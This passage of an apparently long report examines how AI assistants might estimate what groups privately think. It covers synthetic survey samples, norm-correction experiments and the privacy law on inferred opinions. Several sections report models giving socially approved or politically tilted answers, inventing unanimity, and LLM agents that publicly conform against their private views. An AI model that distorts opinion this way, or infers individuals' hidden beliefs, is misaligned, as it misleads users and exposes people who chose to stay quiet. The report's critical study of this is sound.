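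Newer models have since replaced all four, so these error rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The disagreement between the models will probably stay useful for longer, because it shows that developers can't assume an assistant will use a poll well just because it has one. The study also covered only whole countries, and Powdthavee and Geiger warn that the results may not hold for regions, cities or demographic groups. Private opinion within a team of twenty is much harder to estimate.

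### Synthetic samples

In a *synthetic sample*, an AI model generates survey answers in place of human respondents. Companies sell these samples as a cheap alternative to polling, and an assistant does something similar when it estimates how a group of people would answer. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, polls only real people, but it published a test of synthetic samples in September 2026.

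Pew's researchers had AI models answer survey questions as *digital twins*, synthetic respondents based on profiles of people, and compared the answers with high-quality polls. They used different models and asked topical and factual questions as well as opinion questions. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), found that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

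The last error matters most when users ask an assistant about private opinion. A model that makes a divided public look unanimous could give its users Allport's "illusion of universality". It could make a false consensus look real, or replace it with an equally false one on the other side.

More detailed descriptions of people don't necessarily fix this. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared answers from three leading models with the results of ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects from health to crime. The models answered as members of groups that differed in sex, age, education, race, income or employment. Their answers were typically less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. For example, if 50% of everyone surveyed distrusts the police but 56% of unemployed people do, the overall average is off by 6 points for unemployed people.

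Ratto's models did worst for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. An assistant that has found a good national poll on office rules may therefore do better to report the result than to adjust it for the age, sex and income of the employee's colleagues. The adjusted figure would sound more relevant to her but could easily be less accurate.

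Synthetic samples can also get the reasons for opinions wrong. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in a magazine for campaign professionals, describes a comparison with the American National Election Studies in which 48% of the relationships estimated from AI-generated answers differed significantly from those in the human data. In nearly a third of those cases, the relationship reversed direction. The results also changed when researchers reworded their prompts or repeated the work after a model update. The piece also mentions a more successful test in Chile, where synthetic answers matched human answers to some questions about trust very well, though accuracy varied between questions and groups.

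Models do better when they have detailed information about each person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a study that built twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The study reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Relative accuracy is the share of a person's answers that the twin matches, divided by the share that the person repeats when retaking the survey. If people repeat 80% of their answers and their twins match 68%, the relative accuracy is 68 / 80 = 85%. But a researcher had to interview everyone first, so this isn't evidence that a model can work out the opinions of people who haven't spoken to it.

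Nearly all these tests also compare synthetic answers with what people told a survey. A synthetic sample that matched every direct-question poll in Russia would get a perfect score while reproducing whatever insincere support those polls contain. Elections are a partial exception, because voters choose in secret and the count reveals what they chose. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested synthetic data on 14 races. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 points for polling averages on the same day. Fourteen races are too few to estimate the size of the difference with much precision. The test also doesn't show how well models predict other secrets, since pollsters ask about elections constantly and a model has plenty of material to draw on.

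Verasight sells surveys of human respondents, and Pew has built its reputation on them, so neither has much reason to welcome synthetic samples, which are cheaper. But Ratto's academic study also found large errors in synthetic samples, and even Verasight accepts that they can reproduce broad partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions. An assistant can usually retrieve a real poll on those questions anyway.

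### Why models favour respectable answers

People sometimes give the answers they expect others to approve of, a tendency known as *social desirability bias*. It is one source of the sensitivity bias in human surveys. Models show a similar pattern, even though they face no social consequences for their answers. A likely cause is that developers train them not to produce offensive or prejudiced text, and this training also affects their answers when they are asked to imitate people who hold such views.

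Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, measured this bias by generating 5,441 synthetic respondents, as many as in a sample from the 2020 American National Election Studies. Each had a race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance and interest in politics. Two Llama models and GPT-4.1 mini then answered ten questions as these respondents, on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and health insurance. The synthetic respondents chose socially approved answers more often than the real ones did.

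On every question where Chapala and colleagues could identify an approved answer, it was also the more left-leaning one, so the models' answers may partly reflect a political lean rather than a preference for respectability. Either would distort an assistant's estimate of private opinion. The human respondents may also have made their own answers more respectable, so the gap between the models and private opinion could be larger than the study measured. The earlier evidence on list experiments suggests that this effect is usually small in surveys, so it probably adds a few points at most.

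Chapala and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompts. Asking the model to be sincere or to think analytically didn't systematically help. More neutral questions about what "this respondent" would think brought two of the three models closer to the human answers, but most of the average improvements may not carry over to questions outside the study. The third-person wording alone gave more reliable results for the smaller Llama model and for one of the two measures of bias in GPT-4.1 mini. An assistant may therefore estimate opinion somewhat better when asked about other people, but developers can't remove the bias just by telling the model to be honest.

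Indirect questions, which help with human respondents, don't seem to solve the problem either. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave people and eleven models short descriptions of invented people, for example an immigrant with a certain religion, job and level of German. They varied the details at random and asked for a judgement, such as how close a relationship the respondent could imagine with the person. Human respondents find it harder to tell what such a study is about, so they have less reason to be careful about their answers. About 500 people took part in each of four experiments.

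In the experiment on social distance, people in Germany rated Muslims and people from mostly Muslim countries less favourably. Some models did the reverse and rated Syrians significantly better than Poles or Ukrainians. The tendency was particularly strong in models trained to follow instructions, as ordinary chat assistants are. These models still produced negative stereotypes in less explicit tasks, so they had learned prejudice from their training data but didn't express it when a description named the group. Running a list experiment on synthetic respondents would therefore be pointless, since the method works by protecting people who have something to hide.

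The bias doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. A model that favoured tolerant answers would have come closer to the truth about Katz's fraternity members than they did, but it would have repeated the Vassar students' mistake about how liberal their peers were. The model would have had no real information about the group in either case.

Models also have a version of the false consensus effect, the tendency to see one's own choices as relatively common. Choi, Hong and Kim (2025), in *People will agree what I think*, found it in popular models and showed that prompt style makes it stronger or weaker. A model's "own choice" is the answer it gives when asked for its opinion. If training makes a model favour one side of an issue, the model may overestimate how many people are on that side. A user who asks whether most people privately agree with a respectable view could therefore get a "yes"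 that reflects the developer's training more than the public's opinion.

When two assistants disagree, a user has reason to suspect that an estimate is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because two assistants can make the same error if their developers trained them on similar text and discouraged the same answers.

### A simulation of pluralistic ignorance among AI agents

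Researchers have also studied groups made up of many copies of a model. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) uses 100 scenarios about matters such as office attendance, campus drinking and wedding spending, each with a group of twenty AI agents. The prompts gave sixteen agents private reasons to oppose a rule and gave the other four agents reasons to support it. The opponents' prompts also described signs that most people supported the rule and told the agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in".

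YS first asked each agent for its opinion in private, then let the group talk for two rounds. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of the agents that were opposed in private made neutral or supportive statements in the group. Social and workplace scenarios produced the most conformity. A scripted speaker then voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them, and the group talked for two more rounds. YS counted a *cascade* if opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points. This happened in 48% of scenarios with GPT-4o, at most 26% with any other model, and none with Kimi-K2.7.

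YS removed the instruction to fit in and the description of apparent support to test whether the agents were only following instructions. Between 52% and 92% still conformed. The instructions therefore don't explain all the conformity, but developers train chat models to be agreeable, and YS counted diplomatic remarks that took no side as conforming. YS scored the statements using keywords, and the results matched human judgments in 82 of 100 cases. In those 100 cases, the keyword method found less conformity than the judges did, so the true rates may be higher.

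The rarity of cascades is weak evidence about human societies. In Kuran's model, dissent spreads because people differ in how much they mind hiding their views, and because each new dissenter makes it safer for the next to speak. YS gave all sixteen opponents in a scenario the same private reasons and didn't vary their personalities. The opponents also had no jobs or friendships to lose, so speaking up carried no real risk that could fall when somebody else did it. The result depended heavily on which model played the agents, even in the same scenarios, and on the threshold for counting a cascade. Lowering the threshold from 30 points to 10 raises the average rate across the models from 16% to 35%.

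There was also no matching experiment with people. YS contrasts the agents with the Arab Spring and the fall of the Berlin Wall, but those events are famous because a cascade did happen. Nobody has counted the times when someone voiced a doubt, in a staff meeting for example, and nobody else spoke up. Human groups might abandon a false consensus in half of the cases where one person speaks out, or in one out of fifty, so we can't say whether the agents were less likely than people to do so.

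The simulation is more informative about how a model might misread a group. After the discussions, YS privately asked opposing agents what share of their group opposed the rule. The true figure was always 80%. GPT-4o agents guessed 49% on average and GPT-4o mini agents guessed 66%, so the GPT-4o mini agents conformed even though most of them knew they were in the majority. (The figures for Kimi-K2.7 contradict each other, since the average guess was 42% but almost no agents reportedly guessed below 50%.) The prompts had described apparent support for the rule, which probably lowered the guesses. Still, an assistant that reads the employee's meeting notes has much the same material, a record full of praise from people who may not mean it.

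## What happens when people learn what others think

If an assistant correctly told the employee that most of her team disliked the office rule, she would know something her colleagues didn't. Whether anyone then criticised the rule would depend on how much support each person wanted before speaking up, and on what each believed the others knew.

### Thresholds and cascades

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described collective behaviour using *thresholds*. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he does. Thresholds can differ because, in Kuran's terms, integrity matters more to some people than to others.

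Suppose ten colleagues all dislike the rule, but each will criticise it only after a certain number of the others have. Their thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nobody speaks, because even the two with a threshold of 1 are waiting for somebody else. If one of those two has a bad commute and stops caring what anyone thinks, his threshold drops to 0 and he criticises the rule. The other colleague with a threshold of 1 then joins him. Two critics are enough for the colleague with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

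A small gap in the sequence of thresholds stops this. If the colleague with a threshold of 3 had a threshold of 4 instead, only three people would speak, because everyone else would be waiting for at least four to speak first.

All ten people dislike the rule in each group, so even a perfect survey of private opinion couldn't predict how many would speak. The average thresholds are also nearly the same, at 4.6 in the group that stays silent, 4.5 in the group where everyone speaks and 4.6 in the group that stops at three. A survey of how brave people are would therefore need to measure each person's threshold rather than the average.

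Telling the ten that they all agree doesn't necessarily break the silence, because they are waiting for others to speak, not just to agree. It might lower their thresholds, since criticism feels safer among people who share it. It might also change whether they expect others to speak. If the two people with a threshold of 1 each felt sure that the other would speak, both would speak and the other eight would follow, even if no one's threshold had changed. But each would need some reason to think that the other was about to speak.

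### Private answers and public announcements

The political scientist Michael Chwe has argued that people often need *common knowledge* to act together. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose that 600,000 of a country's million office workers dislike attendance rules, and that each of them would join a one-day walkout if she expected 100,000 others to join. A polling company sends each of the million workers a separate letter with the true figure. Anna, who dislikes the rules, now knows that most workers agree with her, but she doesn't know that Ben, who also dislikes them, got a letter too. As far as she can tell, Ben still thinks he is in a small minority and won't walk out, so she doesn't either. Ben and the other workers reason the same way, so nobody walks out even though they all have the figure.

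If the company announced the same figure on the evening news, Anna would know that Ben had probably seen it, and that he would expect her to have seen it too. The letters could have the same effect if each included a note that every worker had received an identical letter, provided people believed the note and expected others to read their letters.

An assistant that answers a million users in separate chats is much more like the company that sends plain letters. A user may guess that other people would get the same answer if they asked, but she doesn't know who has asked. This could change if it became widely known that a popular assistant gave everyone the same poll result. Press coverage of the answers might then have more effect than the answers themselves.

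The difference could hurt the employee. If an assistant convinces her that most of the team agrees with her, she may criticise the rule at the next meeting and expect support. Her colleagues haven't had that conversation, and each may still believe he is nearly alone. One speaker's doubts didn't set off a cascade in most of YS's simulated teams. The same could happen at her meeting, leaving her the only one to speak even if she is right about the team's private opinion.

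Many decisions don't require this much coordination. A person who wants to know whether his neighbours will think badly of him can act on an answer given only to him, even if the neighbours don't know each other's views.

### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

The best evidence that a private correction can change behaviour comes from Riyadh, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 and brought them to a hotel in groups of about 30. Each group came from one part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the 29 others. The men answered questions on their phones, and the researchers could not match answers to names.

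Of these men, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. About three quarters guessed too low. A random half then saw a chart of their group's actual answers. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs.

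The chart raised the share of men who chose the job service from 23% to 32%. The increase came from men who had underestimated support, among whom sign-ups rose by 57% from a base of 21%. The other men were already more likely to sign up, and the chart made no difference to them. This pattern is consistent with a false belief about the neighbours holding some men back. A general wish to please the researchers would not easily explain it, because that would have affected both groups.

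Only half the men in the room saw the chart, each on his own phone, so the figure wasn't common knowledge. Showing it still worked, probably because a man who signs his wife up mainly needs to think that his neighbours won't disapprove. Because the men saw the figure privately, the experiment resembles a private chat with an assistant more closely than most studies of public campaigns do.

Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and got usable answers from about three quarters of them. Among those who had seen the chart, about 16% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. About 6% reported an interview, compared with 1%. The number of wives who actually worked outside the home didn't rise significantly, though the study was too small to detect a modest change. The men who had seen the chart still believed more of their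 neighbours supported women's work. The husbands' own reports are weaker evidence than the choice between the gift card and the service.

A second experiment avoided that problem. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The company told a random group of the women that 82% of about 1,500 young married men in a national survey had agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 33% of the women in this group chose the mall job, compared with 18% of the rest. According to the company's records, 26% of the group and 15% of the rest turned up to do it.

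The support seems to have been real. In the national survey, a list experiment put agreement at 80%, almost the same as when men were asked directly. In another survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged opinion far more than those who discussed it often. So Saudi men could misjudge each other's views without many of them lying, because the subject rarely came up.

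Among the 65 men in the main experiment who personally thought women should not be allowed to work outside the home, sign-ups rose by about 11 percentage points from a base of 11%, but the group is too small to rule out chance. If the rise was real, seeing the chart may have changed some of these men's minds, or they may have felt pressure to go along with a majority they now knew about. Bursztyn and colleagues couldn't tell which because they didn't ask the men for their opinions again. A correction that frees a hidden majority can also put new pressure on the real minority.

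The results also depend on how the question is worded. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely found the same underestimation when it repeated the original questions, but markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family. A man can believe that women should be allowed to work and still think his children would suffer if his wife did. An assistant that reported the 82% as "most young Saudi husbands want their wives to work" would be making a claim the figure doesn't support.

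### Climate change and campus drinking

Correcting people's beliefs about what others think and do about climate change has had mixed results. In one experiment, Peter Andre and colleagues told Americans how many other Americans try to fight global warming, or how many think people should try. Donations to a climate charity rose, most of all among people who were sceptical about climate change.

Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, found much smaller effects. They surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. Among those who accepted that human activity at least partly causes climate change, they told a random half how many people in their country agreed. Willingness to voice that opinion rose by 0.05 standard deviations, an effect so small that it may have been zero. The information didn't affect people's willingness to change their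 lifestyle, their support for government action, or their belief that their fellow citizens could make a difference.

One possible reason is that the message only partly corrected people's guesses. In Brazil, 88% of people accept that humans contribute to climate change. In a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, those who hadn't read the message guessed 64% on average and those who had guessed 73%, so a single true statistic closed less than half of the gap.

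Another explanation is that most participants probably already knew they were in the majority. The average guess was above 60% in all 11 countries, so each had a perception gap but no hidden majority. Someone who thinks two thirds of her country agrees with her has little reason to keep quiet, and learning that the figure is 88% doesn't give her much reason to fly less. The message was also about what causes climate change, while most of the outcomes were about what to do. In Riyadh, the men learned what their neighbours thought about the choice they were making.

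A message about people's willingness to pay might do better. In the 125-country survey that Powdthavee and Geiger used, 69% of people were willing to give money, but people thought only 43% were, so the willing were a hidden majority. Powdthavee and Geiger describe the evidence on climate corrections as mixed, with the largest effects where perception gaps are large. Some of the more encouraging results may also overstate the effect. Geiger and colleagues point out that many earlier environmental experiments used made-up figures instead of real polls, and a made-up consensus can be further from people's guesses than the true one. An honest assistant has to use real figures, so its corrections would probably have smaller effects.

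Drinking at American colleges has the longest record of attempts to correct people's beliefs about what others think. In an early success reported in 1998, Schroeder and Prentice randomly assigned 143 new Princeton students to group discussions of either how students misjudge each other's views on drinking or how individuals can drink responsibly. Four to six months later, the students who had discussed the misjudgement reported drinking less than the others. They had also learned about it together, so each student knew that the others in the room knew.

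Later trials were less promising. Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues reviewed the research in *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students* (2015) for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials. They concluded that the effects were too small to matter for policy or practice. Across 11 studies with 7,198 participants, the correction lowered peak blood alcohol from an average of 0.144% to 0.135% after four months or more, and they rated this evidence as low quality. One form of feedback cut drinking from 2.74 days a week to 2.42, but group sessions and marketing campaigns had no effect on the number of days.

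Many of these programmes told students how much others drank, but the students in Prentice and Miller's studies had misjudged how comfortable others were with drinking. Students may also reject the figures. Someone whose friends have eight drinks at a party will find it hard to believe a poster saying that most students have no more than four. People also drink for reasons other than approval. A student who drinks only to fit in might stop when she learns that her friends are uneasy about it, but one who enjoys drinking doesn't have that reason to stop.

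### When the truth discourages people

Telling people a true average can also make some of them behave worse. In a 2007 study, Wesley Schultz and colleagues left notes at homes in San Marcos, California, saying how much electricity the household used and how much its neighbours used on average. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less began to use more. Psychologists call this the *boomerang effect*. When the researchers added a smiling face to the notes for low users, to show that others approved of saving energy, the increase largely disappeared.

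Information about opinions could have the same effect. A correction pushes everyone the same way only if everyone was wrong in the same direction. Suppose twelve of the employee's colleagues dislike the rule and the team's average guess is four, but one colleague guessed fifteen and was about to complain. Learning the true figure should encourage most of the team but might discourage him.

In other cases, people do less *because* they learn that others will do more. The threshold model rules this out, since it assumes that each extra speaker makes the next person more willing. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption with 1,234 university students in Hong Kong before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, students said whether they planned to join and guessed how many others in the study did. The day before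 the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two thirds of them that 17% of the students in the study planned to march. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Student's earlier guess | Marched, without the true figure | Marched, with the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who learned that more people planned to march than they had thought became less likely to march, while those who learned that fewer people planned to march became more likely to. Only 37 of the students marched in total, and the decrease among those who had guessed too low could be due to chance. The statistical evidence for the increase among those who had guessed too high is much stronger, though it rests on a comparison with one person.

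Some students may have felt that a large march could succeed without them, or that joining a small one would reveal more about their convictions. Cantoni and colleagues found that students thought a bigger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. They think the result depends on the setting. The marches were part of a long movement, in a city whose government then protected the right to protest. People may still wait for a crowd in places where a single protest could bring down a dictator or end in disaster.

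The experiment also shows that people often don't act on their plans. Although 17% of students planned to march, only 3% reported doing so. Low guessers who weren't told how many planned to march expected a turnout of about 8% among the students in the study. Learning about the plans raised this to about 13%, so accurate information about others' intentions made their turnout predictions less accurate. If an assistant tells the employee that twelve colleagues dislike the rule, she could make the same mistake by expecting all twelve to support her at the meeting.

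### When the hidden view is hostile to others

The Saudi experiment made it easier for men to act on a view that many outsiders welcome, but the same process can also bring out views that other people have good reason to fear. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) studied this after Donald Trump won the 2016 American presidential election. An election is an unusually powerful way to correct beliefs about what others think, because people vote in secret and then everyone sees the count and knows that others have seen it.

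In 2018, researchers recruited 1,600 people from around Pittsburgh. Half read that Trump had won the wider metropolitan area, and half read that Hillary Clinton had won the county. Both statements were true. The researchers then offered each person an extra dollar to authorise a donation to a strongly anti-immigration group, at no cost to the participant. They promised some participants that their decision would stay anonymous. They told others that their individual decisions would appear on a website for participants from the area, in wording that suggested their names might appear too.

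When the decision was anonymous, 30% of the Clinton group and 31% of the Trump group authorised the donation. When they thought others might find out, the figures were 20% and 33%. The news of a Trump win therefore removed the penalty for showing hostility to immigrants, but didn't seem to make anyone more hostile. The Trump group also thought anti-immigrant views were more common locally, guessing 50% on average, compared with 43% in the Clinton group. Both groups guessed after deciding on the donation, so some people may have adjusted their guesses to justify their decision.

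The comparison can't show whether Trump's win encouraged people or Clinton's win inhibited them. An earlier experiment, run in the weeks around the election, suggests that Trump's win encouraged them. Before the vote, people were less willing to donate when a surveyor could see their choice, and this difference disappeared after Trump won.

Observers also became more forgiving. In a further experiment, about 1,800 self-identified Democrats divided $2 between themselves and someone who had donated to the anti-immigration group. They gave more if the person had donated publicly in an area Trump had won than in one Clinton had won. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that a public donation in a Trump area seemed a weaker sign of the donor's own views, since he might have been trying to please his neighbours.

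These results raise a problem for assistants because every statement about the election was true. If a hidden view is hostile to immigrants, an accurate answer can make people more willing to express it in front of immigrants, even if nobody's private opinion changes. Choosing one true statement over another also changed public donations by 13 points, so an assistant could influence behaviour by choosing which accurate figure to mention.

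### What political opponents think of each other

Some corrections reduce hostility, because people often overestimate how extreme the other side is or how much it dislikes them. Jeffrey Lees and Mina Cikara found in 2020 that American partisans overestimated how negatively the other party would react to their own party's actions. Telling people about the error made them less likely to think their opponents were deliberately obstructive. This kind of correction can work without anyone speaking up, so it doesn't depend on thresholds or common knowledge.

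In 2022, Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans thought support for political violence on the other side was several times higher than it was. Reading the real figures reduced people's own support for violence by about a third in one experiment, and in another the reduction was still detectable about a month later. People may support violence partly because they expect to need it in self-defence, in which case learning the true figures removes a reason for it. But these experiments measured answers to survey questions, and someone who has just read that hardly anyone supports violence may simply be less willing to say they do.

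Correcting people's beliefs about the other party also carries a risk that the Saudi correction didn't. If the other party is as hostile on a subject as people think, an accurate answer won't reassure them, and if it is more hostile than they think, the answer would make relations worse.

### Strict and loose cultures

A correction might also work differently from one society to another. The psychologist Michele Gelfand distinguishes *tight* cultures, which have strict norms and punish people who break them, from *loose* cultures, which are more tolerant. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, built a mathematical model of how each kind of culture moves from an old norm to a new one. A person in the model can speak for the new norm (A = 1), speak for the old one (A = −1) or stay silent (A = 0), and he chooses whichever gives the highest value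 of

bA − c|A| + k₁PA + k₂SA

Here *b* is the benefit of the new norm and *c* is what a person loses by speaking for either side. P is the person's private attitude and S is what he believes the average attitude to be, both on a scale from −1 (for the old norm) to 1 (for the new). The weight k₁ measures how much he cares about acting on his own view, and k₂ how much he cares about the views he thinks others hold. In tight cultures k₁ is small and k₂ is large, and in loose cultures the reverse is true.

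In an invented example, a man moderately favours the new norm (P = 0.5) but thinks most people oppose it (S = −0.6), and *b* and *c* are both 0.2. In a loose culture, with k₁ = 0.8 and k₂ = 0.2, speaking for the new norm is worth 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.28. Silence is worth 0, so he speaks. In a tight culture, with the two weights swapped, speaking for the new norm is worth 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.48 = −0.38. Speaking for the old norm is worth −0.02, which is also less than 0, so he says nothing.

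Gavrilets and colleagues recommend different remedies for loose and tight cultures. In loose cultures, they would publicise accurate polls and the benefits of the new norm. In tight cultures, they would make it safer to speak, for instance through anonymity or legal protection, so that a few people can go first.

The formula doesn't entirely support this advice. If the man in the tight culture learned that the average attitude was really 0.5, speaking for the new norm would be worth 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, and he would speak. The man in the loose culture was already speaking. But the cost *c* applies to speaking for either norm. In this example, if it were cut to zero without correcting the first man's belief, he would get 0.18 from speaking for the *old* norm, which is better than silence, so he would publicly support something he opposes. Anonymity would help him only if it also made him care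 less about what others think.

The advice makes more sense because the model also assumes that people in tight cultures learn little from watching each other, knowing that public behaviour is a poor guide to private opinion. But a trustworthy secret poll is better evidence than public behaviour. The simulations varied the benefits, the costs, the tightness of the culture and people's starting attitudes, but didn't include a poll that corrected everyone's beliefs at once. The Saudi results suggest that such information can work even where norms about women's work are strict.

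The model is more persuasive about how false impressions arise over time. Even if nobody hides their views, people's attitudes can change faster than their beliefs about what others think. The resulting gap eventually closes, but it peaks earlier and higher in loose cultures and lasts longer in tight ones. If this is right, an assistant that relies on an old poll may try to correct a mistake that people no longer make, especially in a loose culture.

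This model isn't based on data, and the available data are ambiguous. In a comparison of 55 countries, Geiger and colleagues first found larger perception gaps about climate action in tighter cultures. After they accounted for how many people in each country were actually willing to pay, the gaps were slightly larger in looser cultures. Either result could fit a model in which gaps rise and fall, depending on when each country was surveyed.

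### Corrections from a chatbot

In all these experiments, people learned what others thought from researchers, an employer or a printed notice, not from a chatbot. The closest evidence on chatbots concerns facts. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,265 people around the time of the 2024 American election. Participants rated how strongly they believed a statement about a subject such as inflation or immigration, saw three other responses, and could then change their rating. For some participants, one of the three responses came from a bot that used GPT-4o mini and adapted its argument to the person's likely news sources and style of reasoning.

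People who saw the bot's response moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 points for those who saw only human responses. About 70% of them chose to follow the bot at least once, although half said afterwards that they had interacted with a bot. So people will accept a correction even when they suspect it comes from a machine.

Proma and colleagues gave their chatbot the right answer in advance and a database of more than 70,000 news articles. An assistant asked what a team or a country privately thinks often won't have the right answer, and the same persuasive skill would make a wrong estimate more convincing. The experiment also measured beliefs, not behaviour. And someone can accept a chatbot's figure for inflation without trusting what it says about her neighbours' views.

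Researchers could repeat the Riyadh experiment with three groups. One group would get the true figure from a chart, as before, and another would get it from a chatbot. A third would get it from the chatbot and also learn that everyone else in the room had received the same answer. Comparing the first two groups would show whether people act on the figure when it comes from a chatbot. Comparing the last two would show how much weaker the effect is when people don't know that others received the same answer.

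## Privacy of individuals, small groups and chatbot users

In the Riyadh experiment, researchers could tell each man how many of his neighbours supported women's work because they had collected answers that they couldn't match to names. An assistant has no such anonymous answers from the employee's colleagues. If it answers her using their messages or their own chats with it, even a correct answer could expose people who had good reasons to keep quiet.

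### A named colleague

Suppose the employee pastes in three months of messages from the man who praised the rule most warmly, and asks the assistant whether he means it. The assistant might notice that he praises the rule only when he copies in the manager, and that he often complains about train fares. An attentive friend might notice this too, but an assistant could look for such patterns in all twenty people's messages in a few minutes.

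Such a guess is less reliable when fewer people hold the view. Suppose the assistant flags 80% of the people who dislike the rule and 20% of those who don't. In the employee's team, where 12 of 20 dislike it, the assistant would flag 9.6 + 1.6 = 11.2 people on average, and 86% of those flagged would dislike it. If only one person in the team disliked it, the assistant would flag 0.8 + 3.8 = 4.6 people on average, and only 17% of those flagged would dislike it, so a manager looking for that person would mostly suspect the wrong people.

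Models also tend to find an attitude when asked to look for one. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns researchers that Claude will assign a user some attitude even when nothing in the conversation supports it. In an invented example, a user asks for book recommendations, and Claude concludes that he dislikes running because he seems to prefer sitting down. Anthropic recommends giving the model an explicit option to answer "n/a".

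A correct guess can still wrong the colleague. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explains why with her theory of *contextual integrity*, which holds that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. She judges a flow of information by whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. If the man tells the employee over lunch, in confidence, that he hates the rule, she is the right recipient. If she then repeats it to the manager, the recipient and the terms have changed, though the information is the same. She may make the same mistake without noticing if she types it into an assistant whose logs her company can read.

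Inferences are harder to fit into this scheme because nobody sent the information. The man wrote about train fares, and the assistant inferred something about his loyalty. He expected colleagues to read his messages, but not to compile them into a record of what he really thinks.

One objection to the theory is that it defends whatever norms already exist. In an office where nobody discusses the rule, silence may sustain the false consensus. Nissenbaum answers that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the people involved, and the purposes of the setting, better than the old one. An anonymous team poll might pass this test, because colleagues choose whether to answer and nobody learns who said what. A guess about one man's sincerity would probably fail the test, since it tells the team little and he bears all the risk.

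### European law on inferred opinions

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives certain opinions extra protection. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing personal data that reveal someone's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, among other things. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists exceptions, including explicit consent and information that is manifestly public.

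Article 9 also covers opinions that nobody has stated. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of private interests online, including the names of their spouses or partners. Readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself. The court ruled that Article 9 protects data that reveal sensitive information indirectly, through comparison or deduction. It reasoned that a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection.

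The same reasoning applies to political and religious views. If a company used an assistant to infer from staff messages who opposed the government, Article 9 would apply even if no employee had stated their opposition. An opinion about office attendance probably isn't a political opinion, so only the ordinary rules on personal data would apply. But messages about the office rule could also reveal that someone belongs to a union, and Article 9 covers union membership.

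The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), the states want to keep the current definition of personal data but let developers use sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. Negotiations between the institutions could not begin because the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as planned. It also mentioned a European Trade Union Institute study, according to which the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

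Campaigners object to two parts of the package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticises a proposed exception that would let sensitive data stay in an AI system when removing them would take disproportionate effort, and argues that it would weaken protection for explicit and inferred sensitive data. noyb's *AI* (2026) attacks a separate provision that would generally let companies use personal data "in the context of AI" without asking for consent, even data about people who were never their customers. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on a law and economics blog, supports both measures and describes the exception as one for sensitive data that turn up incidentally in training.

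A model might pick up a named blogger's religion from billions of pages without anyone having looked for it. But a user who asks what a named colleague secretly believes is looking for that information, so the case for the exception, even as its supporters describe it, doesn't cover the employee's request.

### What a total reveals about a small group

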